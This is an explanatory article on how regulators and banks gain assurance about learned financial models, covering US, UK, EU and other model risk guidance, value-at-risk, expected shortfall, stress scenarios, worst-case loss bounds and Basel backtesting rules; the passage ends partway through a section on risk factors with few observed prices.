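# Worst-case loss bounds and stress tests as assurance for learned models in financial regulation

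## What does it mean to give assurance about a financial model?

Financial firms use mathematical models to decide whom to lend to, what a contract is worth, what to buy and sell, and how large a loss they should be able to survive. When a model is wrong, the losses can spread beyond the firm to its depositors, its trading partners and sometimes the taxpayer. The public authorities that supervise these firms, such as the US Federal Reserve and the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority, therefore want grounds for relying on the models. Assurance is evidence about a model, or a mechanism around it, that gives an outsider reason to rely on it.

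Assurance takes different forms. A bank may show that its credit model predicted last year's defaults well. A broker may cap the size of any order its trading software can send. A mathematician may prove that a program's output never leaves a certain range. These methods support different claims, and some weaken more than others when a model learns its behaviour from data instead of following a written formula.

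### What financial models do

The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, issued with two other US agencies in April 2026, describes a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theory to turn input data into numerical estimates. This description excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic.

A credit-scoring model uses a loan applicant's income, debts and repayment record to estimate the chance of default. A pricing model uses observable data, such as interest rates and share prices, to value contracts that trade too rarely to have a dependable market price. A trading model forecasts price moves and turns the forecasts into positions, often with no person in between. Some banks also have permission to use their own models to calculate how much capital the rules require of them. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *SS1/23*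 (2023), which sets out what the regulator expects from banks, applies to firms with such permission for the risk that borrowers fail to repay, the risk that market prices move, or the risk that the other party to a trade defaults.

Model risk is the potential for loss from decisions based on a model that is wrong or misused. Misuse matters as much as error. A model that predicts loan defaults may be accurate for salaried homeowners and still cause a bank large losses if it is applied to property developers. The Federal Reserve likewise warns that a sound, accurate model can carry high risk when it is misused. Careful work cannot remove the risk altogether because, as a 2022 consultation draft from the Bank of England notes, a model simplifies a complicated world, often on purpose, and rests on a limited set of observations.

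### Capital, and who loses money first

Capital is the part of a bank's funding that can absorb losses, chiefly shareholders' money and profits the bank has kept. Farag, Harland and Nixon explain in *Bank capital and liquidity*, a 2013 Bank of England primer, that capital is a source of funds which the bank has usually lent out, so the common phrase "holding capital" is misleading because it suggests cash in a vault. A bank might fund £100 of loans with £95 of deposits and £5 from shareholders. If £3 of the loans go bad, the bank can still repay its depositors in full, and the shareholders' stake shrinks to £2. If £6 go bad, the bank owes £95 but has only £94 of assets, so it is insolvent.

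Banks treat expected losses as a cost of doing business, which they cover with interest, and hold capital to absorb any losses beyond that. In an example from Farag and colleagues, a bank lends £1 to each of 100 people and expects five of them to repay nothing. It charges interest of a little over 5%, so the other 95 repay £100 in total. If nine borrowers default instead, the remaining 91 repay about £95.80, and the bank's capital covers the missing £4.20.

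The holders of a bank's capital bear losses first, which protects depositors and other creditors, as the Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) explains. If losses exceed the capital, other people bear the rest. In the UK, a compensation scheme repays a failed bank's depositors up to £120,000 each, according to the Bank of England's *What is capital?*, and in the 2008 crisis the government had to bail out several banks. This is why supervisors do not leave the quality of models to the firms alone. A bank's owners can gain from a model that understates risk and lets the bank hold less capital, while outsiders bear part of the loss if the model is wrong.

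Capital requirements rely on models. The Bank of England reports that UK authorities calibrate most minimum requirements so that a bank has a 99.9% chance of surviving a year's losses. Taken at face value, this means one failure in every thousand bank-years, but the true chance depends on the accuracy of the underlying estimates. The UK rules therefore add a cruder check, the leverage ratio, which compares a bank's capital with its exposures without weighting them for estimated risk.

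### How a learned model differs from a formula

A standard formula for the price of a bond adds up the bond's future payments, each discounted for the interest an investor could have earned while waiting for it, and a person can explain why every term is there. A learned model instead gets its behaviour from parameters fitted to data. Two common types are neural networks, which pass inputs through layers of weighted sums, and ensembles of decision trees, which combine the answers of many small yes-or-no flowcharts. People choose the type of model and the data, and a training algorithm then adjusts the parameters, sometimes millions of them, until the model's errors on past examples are small.

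The distinction is not sharp, since an ordinary regression also has fitted parameters. But a regression for loan defaults might have only ten, and a reviewer can check whether the sign of each makes sense. For example, more debt should mean more defaults. Nobody can check a large neural network this way, because no theory predicts what any single parameter should be.

Learned models are already common in finance. The *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (Garvey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that 75% of the firms surveyed had adopted classical machine learning, which predates today's chatbots. AI had reached at least the pilot stage in fraud detection at 58% of firms and in credit risk modelling at 54%. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025) notes that the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo has also used machine learning to calculate its regulatory capital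 for credit risk.

The usual obstacle to assurance is that complex models are hard to explain. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues argue that a supervisor is unlikely to trust a result that nobody can understand, and that the available tools for explaining complex models can be inaccurate, unstable or misleading. They trace the worry back to 2001, when the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, warned that it could have no confidence in a bank's credit ratings if they came from a "black box" that the bank's own staff did not understand well.

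A formula changes only when somebody edits it, but firms refit learned models as new data arrive. Each refit changes the parameters, so last year's test results may describe a model the firm no longer runs. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *PS6/23*, a companion to its statement on model risk, includes an expectation for models that "recalibrate dynamically", meaning they keep updating themselves.

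The deepest problem is that a model may be used in conditions missing from its training data. Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to fit and test a model and the conditions in which it is used. Farag and colleagues describe how this can happen with loan losses, though they don't use the term: economic shocks change in size and frequency, house prices fall and leave collateral worth less than the loan, or many borrowers default at the same time. All of these may have affected loan losses in 2007–08.

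A formula can also fail in such conditions, but the theory behind it gives some guide to what should happen. A bond's price falls when interest rates rise, whether they start at 3% or 12%. A decision tree trained on years when rates stayed below 5% has no branch for 12%, so it will give the same output as for the highest rates in its data. A neural network will produce some number, but good performance on familiar data is little reason to trust that number. The International Association of Insurance Supervisors, whose guidance Pérez-Cruz and colleagues summarise, asks insurers to ensure that an AI system fails safely or hands over to a person when it cannot make predictions with confidence in new conditions.

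### Five kinds of assurance

The grounds that a firm can offer its supervisor fall roughly into five kinds. Real supervision mixes them.

| Kind of assurance | Claim | Cases covered | Who bears the loss if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documented validation | Independent experts examined the model and judged it fit for its purpose | The uses and conditions they considered | The firm's shareholders, then its creditors; validation provides no money |
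| Tests against outcomes | The model's forecasts agreed closely enough with events | The period of the test | The same people, though a poor record can raise the firm's capital requirement |
| Stress scenarios backed by capital | The firm could take the loss in a named scenario and still have enough capital | The chosen scenarios | Shareholders up to the amount of capital; after that creditors, deposit insurers or taxpayers |
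| Hard limits | Positions, orders or exposures stay under a cap, whatever the model outputs | Every output, as long as the control works | The firm; if the control breaks, possibly its creditors and trading partners |
| Proof | A precisely stated property holds | Every input in a stated set | Whoever relied on it; a proof provides no money |

Validation and tests against outcomes provide evidence about the model itself, but the model can still be wrong. The Federal Reserve acknowledges that material model risk can remain after rigorous validation. Backtesting, which compares a bank's loss forecasts with its daily profits and losses, adds factual evidence, but only about past days.

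Capital can absorb a loss even when the forecast was wrong, provided there is enough of it to cover the loss. The stress scenario is somebody's judgement of how large that loss might be. A hard limit depends even less on the model. If software outside a trading model blocks any position above $100m, the block holds however well or badly the model performs. The block limits only the size of the position, so bounding the loss also requires an assumption about how far prices can move.

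Proof has the widest reach of the five within its stated set of inputs. Formal verification, for instance, proves mathematically that a program or trained model meets a precise specification for every input in that set, including inputs no tester would have thought to try. But a proof about a program such as a neural network cannot establish what share prices will do next week, so a proof about losses has to assume something about the market.

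### A bad day, a named scenario and an upper bound

A simple example illustrates these differences. A learned model sets a position in one stock index once a day. The position can be anywhere from $100m long, which gains when the index rises, to $100m short, which gains when it falls. Daily returns on the index have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1%. The day's loss is the position multiplied by the return, with the sign reversed, so a $100m long position loses $1m when the index falls by 1%.

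Value-at-risk (VaR) is the loss that a portfolio will exceed only with a stated probability over a stated period. If returns follow the normal distribution, or bell curve, 1% of days bring a return more than 2.33 standard deviations below the mean, so the one-day 99% VaR at full position is about $2.33m. With about 250 trading days in a year, a firm that stays at full position should expect to lose more than this on two or three of them. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Market risk terminology* calls VaR a measure of the "worst expected loss" at a given confidence level, which a newcomer could easily mistake for the maximum loss.

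Value at risk (VaR) doesn't measure how far losses can exceed it. Expected shortfall (ES) accounts for the size of those losses by averaging the losses in the worst x% of cases. The Basel capital rules, published by the Bank for International Settlements, require banks that use their own market-risk models to compute ES daily at the 97.5% level, which is the average loss over the worst 2.5% of outcomes. For the index position, that average is about $2.34m.

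The two figures almost coincide only because returns are assumed to follow a bell curve. If returns have the same 1% standard deviation but fatter tails, extreme days are more common. With a Student t distribution with four degrees of freedom, for example, the 99% VaR rises to about $2.65m and the 97.5% ES to about $2.82m. Both figures are forecasts of bad days, and both depend on the whole shape of an estimated distribution.

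A stress scenario does not require a probability distribution. If the index falls 10% in one day, a full long position loses $10m, a full short position gains $10m, and having no position produces no gain or loss. These figures are exact, but they do not show how likely such a fall is or whether a worse one could happen. The loss also depends on the learned model's position when the fall begins, so a careful tester has to try the worst position the model is allowed to take as well as its current one.

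An upper bound covers every case in a stated set. The largest permitted position is $100m, so if the index never moves by more than 20% in a day, in either direction, the day's loss cannot exceed $20m. This is a complete proof, and it does not depend on the model's training, parameters or accuracy. It does require that something keeps the position within its range and that the market stays within 20%. The
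market premise has already failed once. On 19 October 1987 the S&P 500 index of US shares fell by about 20.5%, which would have cost a full long position about $20.5m. The bound also covers only a single day. Over five days, if the model returned to full position each morning, the same reasoning would allow a loss of $100m.

Losses should exceed $2.33m on no more than one day in a hundred, average $2.34m over the worst 2.5% of days, and never exceed $20m if the assumptions hold. A firm that treated $2.33m as its maximum loss would lose more than that several times a year. A firm that held $20m of capital against every such position would be safe on nearly any day, but might find the business not worth running.

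Distribution shift also affects the figures differently. If the market becomes twice as volatile, the correct VaR and ES double to about $4.65m and $4.68m. A firm still using the old VaR would see losses above it on roughly one day in eight, while the $20m bound would stay the same. The figures also differ in what evidence could overturn them. A single loss of $3m is almost no evidence against the VaR forecast, because a supervisor can judge the forecast only by counting the days when losses exceed it over a long period. A single one-day loss of $21m would show that a premise of the bound was false, though decades without such a loss would not show that the premise was true.

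## What evidence does model risk guidance ask for, and does it cover learned models?

A bank that wants its supervisor to rely on a model usually starts with documented validation. The Federal Reserve and two other agencies issued the main US guidance on good validation on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve's covering letter, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), numbers the guidance SR 26-2. The new guidance replaces SR 11-7, which had shaped validation at American banks since April 2011.

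The other two agencies are the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures deposits, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), or Bulletin 2026-13, adopts the same guidance and withdraws several older documents, including a 1997 guide to examining credit-scoring models.

The new guidance covers most of the learned models that banks use to score loans or forecast losses, but not chatbots or AI agents. It describes the kinds of evidence a bank should gather but sets no minimum score for models.

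### Which models the guidance covers

An ensemble of decision trees that estimates a loan applicant's chance of default counts as a model under the guidance because it is complex and applies statistical theory, even though it learns its rules from data. In a footnote, the Federal Reserve explicitly applies the principles to AI models that are neither generative nor agentic. Generative AI produces text, images or computer code, as a chatbot does. Agentic AI carries out tasks by operating other software, such as a payments system, with limited human involvement.

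The agencies leave out both because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". As a result, the guidance can cover only part of a single loan decision. Suppose a language model reads an applicant's bank statements and passes an income figure to a tree ensemble, which estimates the chance of default. The guidance covers the tree ensemble and the quality of its inputs, but not the language model. If the language model misreads $4,000 a month as $40,000, the bank makes the same bad loan whether or not the guidance covers that model. The agencies still expect a bank to use its general risk management to determine the controls for anything outside the guidance.

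They also leave out deterministic rule-based software that has no such theory behind it. For example, a program that rejects every application with a missing signature is not a model, and neither is a simple cap on the size of a trading order, though other rules govern those caps. SR 11-7 had a similar definition without the word "complex", so the 2026 version is a little narrower.

The agencies expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30bn in assets, though it can also matter to smaller banks that rely heavily on complex models.

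### How much evidence a model needs

The agencies tie how closely a bank has to examine a model to the model's materiality, which depends on exposure and purpose. Exposure is how much business depends on the model's output, which a bank can measure by, for example, the size of the loan portfolio. Purpose is what the bank uses the output for. Models that help meet regulatory requirements or manage financial risk generally count as riskier than others.

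A tree ensemble used to decide on $20bn of mortgages is material under any interpretation. A model used to choose which customers receive a marketing email may not be, and the bank might only need to list it, monitor its performance and notice if its use grows.

The agencies treat a model's complexity as part of its "inherent risk", along with its assumptions and the quality of its data, and assess this separately from materiality. A neural network with high inherent risk can therefore be much less material than a ten-parameter regression that prices half the bank's loans, so being learned does not by itself put a model in the top category.

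The Federal Reserve also advises banks to assess their models together. Suppose a bank's models for mortgages, commercial property loans and collateral all use the same forecast of property prices. Each model might pass its own tests, but a bad forecast would still cause errors in all three.

The agencies call the human part of the process "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by objective experts throughout the model's life. The experts need enough knowledge to find the model's faults, enough independence to report them and enough standing to get them fixed. A reviewer whose bonus depends on the model's launch lacks independence, and a junior analyst whose objections can be ignored lacks standing. SR 11-7 described the same idea in terms of incentives, competence and influence.

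### Judging the design when there is no theory

Validation has three components, which the 2026 guidance keeps from SR 11-7: conceptual soundness, outcomes analysis and ongoing monitoring.

Reviewers judge conceptual soundness by examining the model's design, assumptions, data and early tests. A learned model has little theory to check, which the agencies now acknowledge. They write that interpretability measures or benchmarking against other models may be more practical for some models.

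An interpretability measure estimates how much each input contributed to an output. For a rejected loan applicant, it might attribute most of the low score to missed payments and a little to a recent change of address. If the address mattered more than the missed payments, a reviewer would want to know why. But these measures can mislead, as Pérez-Cruz and colleagues warn, so a sensible-looking explanation is weak evidence that the model works sensibly.

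In benchmarking, the bank runs a second model on the same cases. It might compare the tree ensemble with an ordinary regression and study the applicants on whom the two disagree most, which is a good way to find odd behaviour. Agreement between the models is less informative, because the bank probably fitted both to the same past loans. If those loans all come from years of rising house prices, the two models can agree closely and both be wrong when prices fall.

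The agencies also describe tests during development. Out-of-sample testing uses cases the developers held back when fitting the model, and out-of-time testing uses cases from another period, usually a later one. For example, testing a model fitted to loans from 2015–2021 on loans from 2023 gives some evidence about how it performs under distribution shift, but only the shift that occurred between those periods.

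SR 11-7 was more demanding than the 2026 guidance about testing for worst cases. It called for banks to try extreme input values and scenarios outside ordinary expectations, to find the limits beyond which a model stops working. The 2026 list of possible tests does not mention extreme inputs. Banks may still run such tests, and careful ones will, but the current guidance does not indicate that they are expected to.

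### Comparing forecasts with what happened

Outcomes analysis compares a model's forecasts with what happened. Suppose a bank's model forecasts that 2% of 10,000 approved loans will default, or 200 loans, and 260 do. If defaults were independent, chance alone would push the count above about 233 only 1% of the time, so 260 would be strong evidence against the model. But defaults are not independent, because a recession hurts many borrowers at once, so reviewers have to decide whether the extra defaults came from an error in the model or from a bad year.

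Under the guidance, each bank sets its own limits on model error. The agencies say that errors outside these "established performance thresholds" may call for adjustment, recalibration or redevelopment of the model. The 260 defaults are 30% above the forecast, so a bank with a threshold of 20% would have to consider a change, while a bank with a threshold of 50% could follow the guidance without considering one.

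After launch, the bank continues this work through ongoing monitoring. It watches for changes in its products, customers, data and markets, and may respond with an "overlay", a manual correction to the model's output. For example, a lender that shifts from salaried to self-employed borrowers might add a margin to every default estimate until it has enough data on the new borrowers.

Validation normally comes before a model's first use, but the agencies allow exceptions, such as for an urgent business need. In those cases, they suggest monitoring the model more closely or limiting its use. This is one of the few places where the guidance accepts controls on an unvalidated model in place of more evidence.

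Many banks buy models from vendors, who may keep the code, data or method secret. The Federal Reserve says the same principles apply to these models. The bank should understand the vendor's design and development data as far as it can, compare the model's outputs with outcomes, and justify any changes it makes for its own use. If a learned model's workings are secret, the bank has to rely mostly on comparing outputs with outcomes, since it can observe outcomes without the vendor's help.

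### When a retrained model counts as a new one

Retraining complicates validation because a validation report covers only one version of a model. SR 11-7 asked banks to validate material changes and to review every model at least once a year. In 2025, the OCC told community banks that its guidance did not require annual validation. The 2026 guidance has no annual minimum. It lists the frequency and scope of model changes among the factors that determine how often to validate, and it mentions recalibration as a possible remedy when a model performs badly. It does not define when a retrained model becomes a new model.

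Recalibration traditionally means re-estimating the same parameters on newer data, while redevelopment means changing the design. The distinction works well for a regression with ten parameters, because a reviewer can compare the old and new values. It works less well for a neural network, because two training runs of the same design on nearly the same data can produce networks that have equal average accuracy but disagree about many individual borrowers.

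Small changes can also add up. Suppose a bank refits its credit model every month and requires a new validation only when a refit changes more than 5% of lending decisions. Each refit changes 2%, so none triggers a validation. After twelve refits, up to 24% of decisions could differ from the validated model's. The bank can detect this by comparing each new version with the last validated one instead of the previous month's.

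A delay in the evidence is harder to fix. If default means failure to pay within a year, the bank can't fully judge the version it used in January until the following January, by which time it has refitted the model about a dozen times. It can test the refitting procedure by checking whether the monthly versions forecast well as a group. That evidence is useful, but it covers only the versions produced so far, and the next one could still forecast poorly.

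### What happens to a bank that ignores the guidance

The guidance is not binding, and the agencies state that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism". The policy predates 2026. Under rules the agencies adopted in 2021, examiners do not criticise a bank merely for departing from guidance. The Federal Reserve adds that the agencies may still act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or an unsafe or unsound practice. A bank that never validated its main mortgage model could therefore face action if the omission endangered the bank, but not just for lacking a validation report.

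The OCC and FDIC have also limited examiners' criticism of banks more generally. Law360's *OCC, FDIC Raise Bar For Examiners To Criticize Banks* describes new standards meant to focus examiners on material financial risks rather than on process and documentation. Compliance Alliance's *OCC Acts to Improve Transparency and Consistency to Bank Enforcement* explains that, under the OCC's version, examiners may issue a "matter requiring attention" (a formal demand that a bank fix a problem) only when the bank's conduct meets a listed standard.

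The change is appealing because extensive validation paperwork can hide a bad model. But most of the evidence in model risk guidance is process and documentation, and a hidden flaw in a learned model may cause no financial loss until conditions change. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee wants the agencies to scrap the limits on bank examiners, warning that they could obstruct the oversight needed to keep up with AI-enabled risks.

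### What examiners consider for generative and agentic AI

The April guidance left a gap in the areas where AI was changing fastest. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* objected that bankers would have to sort out for themselves many concerns about AI, especially agents. The agencies had promised to issue a request for information on banks' use of AI "in the near future". Such requests are formal calls for comments and often come before new guidance or rules.

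It was still only planned in July, according to the consulting firm CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), and the agencies do not appear to have published it by early December 2026. They had asked similar questions in March 2021, when they sought comments on how banks used AI and what controls were appropriate, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Agencies Seek Information on Banks’ Use of AI, Machine Learning* (2021).

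The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), issued on 4 November 2026 as Bulletin 2026-54, partly filled the gap. It concerns ordinary business uses of AI, such as credit decisions, payments and fraud detection. Following an executive order, the OCC uses "super intelligence" for the technologies that US law previously called artificial intelligence. OCC staff prepared the document with the help of AI, and a human reviewed and approved it.

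The framework is for bank examiners and has sixteen components, including data governance, cybersecurity, testing and internal audit. The OCC expects it to be most useful for generative and agentic AI, because Bulletin 2026-13 already applies to other models. Examiners should not treat AI as a separate category of risk. If an AI system makes bad loans, for example, the bank should manage the result as credit risk.

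Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that a bank may document what an agent is and is not designed to do, which data and systems it may use, what actions it could take and when a person should review or suspend it. For a payments agent, the document might allow refunds of up to $200 and require approval for anything larger. Unlike a validation report, this document describes what the agent can do to the bank and its customers, and the bank can check it without understanding the agent's parameters. But the documented limits restrain the agent only if other software enforces them.

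The framework also includes an illustrative method for sorting uses into risk tiers, in which the OCC suggests classifying them by their possible consequences, how much agency the bank has delegated and the degree of human oversight, rather than by technical sophistication. In its example, a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft documents. The April guidance would exclude many simple rules-based systems. The November approach makes more sense for judging losses, since a simple program with access to the payment system can lose money as quickly as a sophisticated one.

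The range, rigour, frequency and independence of testing also depend on how material the use is. Banks may adapt validation to systems that a vendor updates continuously or that give different answers to the same question. Monitoring can cover average performance and rare events that could cause material harm. Monitoring rare events is the closest the framework comes to worst-case thinking, but the framework gives no method for estimating how bad such an event could be.

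None of this binds banks. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) notes that the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against the framework. A sensible bank will still read it, because it lists what examiners may ask about.

The umbrella group for state agencies, which supervise about 79% of US banks, published its own questions, document lists and risk tiers for AI examinations in September, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026). In October, *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reported that three top US regulators were asking banks whether they could control increasingly autonomous systems.

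### How other jurisdictions treat learned models

Supervisors outside the US tend to exclude less from their guidance. In the UK, the Prudential Regulation Authority's (PRA) SS1/23 took effect in May 2024 and has no exclusion for generative AI. It also asks banks to consider applying relevant parts of their model controls to complex deterministic rules that materially affect business decisions, a kind of software the US agencies exclude. In October 2025 the PRA held two meetings with 21 firms on how to apply SS1/23 to AI and machine learning (Bank of England, *The PRA holds model risk management roundtable on artificial intelligence*, 2025).

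In July 2025, the European Central Bank added a section on machine learning to its guide to internal models, which covers only the models that banks use to calculate regulatory capital. A bank has to be able to explain a machine learning model adequately, and the model's performance has to justify its complexity. A bank should therefore have trouble defending a neural network that forecasts defaults barely better than a regression.

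Canada's Guideline E-23, which takes effect in May 2027, includes AI and machine learning in its definition of a model, so banks and insurers there will not have to decide which set of principles applies. Singapore's central bank proposed guidelines on AI risk in November 2025 that would apply to all financial institutions and cover generative AI and agents.

Unlike all of these, the EU's AI Act is law, and it aims more to protect the people an AI system affects than to keep the bank solvent. It classes systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk, except those used to detect fraud. Providers of high-risk systems must achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness, make the systems as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and state their accuracy in the instructions. The Act sets no minimum accuracy, and providers normally assess their own compliance. These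 duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest.

The Act also has the clearest answer to the problem of retraining. A provider of a system that continues to learn can describe planned changes in the first assessment, and changes within that description do not require a new one. This resembles a bound on the model's future behaviour, but the provider does not have to prove that the system will stay within that description.

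| Document | Generative AI | Retraining |
|---|---|---|
| SR 26-2 (US) | Excluded | Validation depends on how often and how far the model changes |
| OCC Bulletin 2026-54 (US) | Main subject | Banks may reassess after material changes and adapt validation to continuous updates |
| SS1/23 (UK) | Not excluded | Specific expectation for models that recalibrate dynamically |
| ECB guide to internal models | Concerns capital models only | Under EU capital rules, material changes need the supervisor's permission |
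| Guideline E-23 (Canada) | Included | Review again after significant changes |
| Proposed AI guidelines (Singapore) | Included | Part of monitoring and change management |
| AI Act (EU), for credit scoring | Included if used for this purpose | No new assessment for changes described in advance |

None of these documents requires or forbids a mathematical proof or a numerical bound on losses. Under SR 26-2, a proof that a credit model's estimated risk never falls when an applicant's debt rises would be part of the evidence on conceptual soundness. The bank would get no formal credit for the proof, and reviewers would weigh it alongside the benchmark comparisons and test results.

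### Principles or a pass mark

The first argument for principles over fixed tests is that models differ. A rule that default forecasts must be within one percentage point of the outcome would be very loose for mortgages with a 0.5% default rate and very strict for loans to new businesses with a 15% default rate. The Federal Reserve says more broadly that a practice suited to one bank can be inappropriate at another with different risks. Developers can also tune a model until it passes a fixed test, which is easy with a learned model that has thousands of parameters.

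Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's top bank regulator, has argued that banks should decide for themselves how best to use new technology (Campbell, 2026, *Fed's Bowman*). Patrick Harker, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (2026) that examiners already have usable tools for AI.

The objection is that without a pass mark, an outsider can't tell how much a successful validation means. Two banks can look at the same 260 defaults and reach opposite, well-documented verdicts. The problem is worse for learned models. A sceptical supervisor can check the theory behind a pricing formula and largely ignore the bank's thresholds, but the evidence for a neural network is mostly test results, so whoever sets the thresholds largely decides whether the model passes.

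Banks can reduce the problem by fixing their thresholds before they see the results, as the agencies' phrase "established performance thresholds" suggests. But a bank can still choose a lenient threshold at the start. Supervisors set the threshold themselves in one narrow area, the models that calculate capital for trading losses, where the rules fix in advance how many bad forecasts a bank may make.

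## How do capital rules test a bank's own loss forecasts?

Banks with large trading businesses can ask to use their own models to calculate capital for market risk, the risk of losing money when market prices change. The Basel Committee's *Internal models approach* is the international standard for these models, but it binds banks only in countries that have adopted it.

Backtesting, the best-known test, counts the days when a bank's losses exceed its model's value-at-risk (VaR) forecast. These days are called exceptions. A year of data is often too little to tell a good model from a mediocre one. The rules partly compensate for this by raising a bank's capital requirement as its exceptions accumulate.

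### Permission for each trading desk

Supervisors approve internal models desk by desk. A trading desk is a group of traders with a common strategy, such as buying and selling government bonds. For any desk without approval, the bank must use the standardised approach, in which the rules supply the formula and the numbers that go into it.

To get approval, a bank needs a risk control unit that is independent of its traders, a model with a record of reasonable accuracy and a year of test results. It can't leave a desk out just because the standardised approach would require less capital for it. After approval, the bank repeats the tests every quarter. If the desks that pass account for less than 10% of its market-risk capital, the bank can no longer use internal models for any desk.

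### Counting exceptions

The bank-wide backtest compares the model's one-day 99% VaR with the bank's daily results over the previous 250 trading days. Each day with a loss greater than VaR counts as one exception, however large the loss. For the $100m index position described earlier, which had a VaR of $2.33m, a loss of $2.4m and a loss of $9m would each count as one exception.

The bank compares its VaR forecast with two measures of profit and loss. Actual profit and loss includes trades made during the day, while hypothetical profit and loss assumes that the bank kept the previous evening's positions. The rules use whichever measure produces more exceptions. Both measures exclude fees, because fee income could hide trading losses. Actual profit and loss matters for a learned model that trades all day, because the VaR forecast covers only the portfolio the bank held the night before.

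If the VaR is correct and the days are independent, each day has a 1% chance of an exception, and the expected number is 2.5 a year. The probability of exactly *k* exceptions is:

P(*k*) = C(250, *k*) × 0.01^*k* × 0.99^(250 − *k*)

Here C(250, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* days out of 250. Adding up the terms shows that a correct model has a 10.8% chance of five or more exceptions.

If the VaR is too low and covers only 98% of days, the model produces exceptions at twice the correct rate. It still has a 43.9% chance of four or fewer exceptions, according to the Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach*, so a supervisor who rejected every model with five or more would accept that share of these faulty models. The same rule would reject about one correct model in nine. Raising the threshold to seven would reduce wrongful rejections to 1.4%, but the supervisor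 would then accept 76% of the faulty models.

No single threshold works well, so the Committee uses three coloured zones. Amber starts at five exceptions, because a correct model has at least a 95% chance of producing five or fewer. Red starts at ten, where the chance of producing ten or fewer reaches 99.99%.

| Share of days the "99%" VaR really covers | Green: 0–4 exceptions | Amber: 5–9 | Red: 10 or more | Average capital multiplier |
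|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 89.2% | 10.8% | under 0.1% | 1.53 |
| 98% | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% | 1.66 |
| 97% | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% | 1.82 |
| 95% | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% | 1.97 |

The test is good at catching very bad models but often misses slightly bad ones. It probably performs worse in practice than the table suggests, because volatile days tend to cluster, and so do exceptions. A single volatile month can therefore push a decent model into the amber zone.

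### Why a weak test is still useful

In the green zone, a bank multiplies its modelled capital figure by 1.50. The multiplier rises to 1.70 at five exceptions and then, with each further exception, to 1.76, 1.83, 1.88, 1.92 and finally 2.00 at ten. In the red zone, the supervisor may also forbid the bank to use the model.

The size of the first increase in the multiplier, from 1.50 to 1.70, follows from arithmetic. Five exceptions in 250 days suggest that the VaR covers 98% of days instead of 99%. Under a bell curve, the loss at the 99th percentile is about 1.13 times the loss at the 98th, and 1.70 is about 1.13 times 1.50. If the model is that faulty, the penalty restores roughly the right amount of capital. Supervisors can act on weak evidence because a bank that was merely unlucky only has to fund itself with somewhat more capital for a while, which is much less disruptive than losing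 permission to use the model.

The penalty also reduces the gain from understating risk, but doesn't eliminate it. Suppose a bank shrinks all its loss forecasts by 12%, which lowers the coverage of its VaR from 99% to 98%. Its average multiplier rises from 1.53 to 1.66, but its capital requirement is still about 4% lower than with a correct model. Shrinking the forecasts by 29% lowers coverage to 95% and the requirement by about 8.5%. That bank would be in the red zone four years out of five, so the rest of the deterrent has to come from the threat of losing permission to use its own model.

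Individual desks face a looser test. A desk moves to the standardised approach if it has more than 12 exceptions in a year at the 99% level, or more than 30 at the 97.5% level. A correct model would average 2.5 exceptions at the 99% level and about 6 at the 97.5% level. According to the Committee's probabilities, a desk whose "99%" VaR covers only 95% of days would stay within the limit of 12 about half the time.

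### The capital figure behind the test

Although the backtest uses VaR, the Basel Committee bases the capital requirement on expected shortfall at the 97.5% level, calibrated to a period of stress. The bank looks for the 12 months, in a history going back at least to 2007, that would have been worst for the portfolio it has today. Many risk factors (the prices and rates that drive a portfolio's value) lack data that old, so the bank uses a reduced set with a long history and then scales up the result:

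ES = ES(reduced set, stress period) × ES(full set, past year) ÷ ES(reduced set, past year)

The scaling ratio has a minimum of 1, so calm recent markets can't pull the figure below its stressed level.

The rules also assume that a bank needs time to exit a bad position: ten days for the shares of large companies and up to 120 days for some credit risks. For the index position, the one-day ES of $2.34m becomes about $7.4m over ten days. If daily volatility in the stress period was 2.5% instead of 1%, the figure rises to $18.5m, and the minimum multiplier of 1.5 raises it to about $28m. That is more than the $20m worst-case bound calculated earlier, but that bound covered only one day.

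A bank's model may also estimate that losses in one market tend to coincide with gains in another. The rules let the bank count only half of the resulting reduction in ES across broad classes of risk. If shares and interest rates each have an ES of $10m and the model's combined ES is $12m, the bank has to use $16m, halfway between $12m and the sum of $20m.

No test checks this capital figure directly. The backtest covers a one-day VaR based on recent data, so a model can pass it every year while badly underestimating losses over ten days of crisis. The gap between what is tested and what determines capital is wider for the risk that a bond issuer defaults, which banks model separately at a 99.9% level over one year. The Basel Committee concedes that robust backtesting of those models "will not be possible" and relies on stress tests and sensitivity analysis instead.

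### Risk factors with too few real prices

A model has little data to learn from when trades are rare. The Basel Committee therefore requires evidence of real prices, meaning completed trades or firm quotes, before a bank can include a risk factor in its expected shortfall (ES) model. The bank needs at least 100 such prices in a year, or at least 24 with no 90-day period containing fewer than four. Only one price a day counts, and the data must also meet quality standards.

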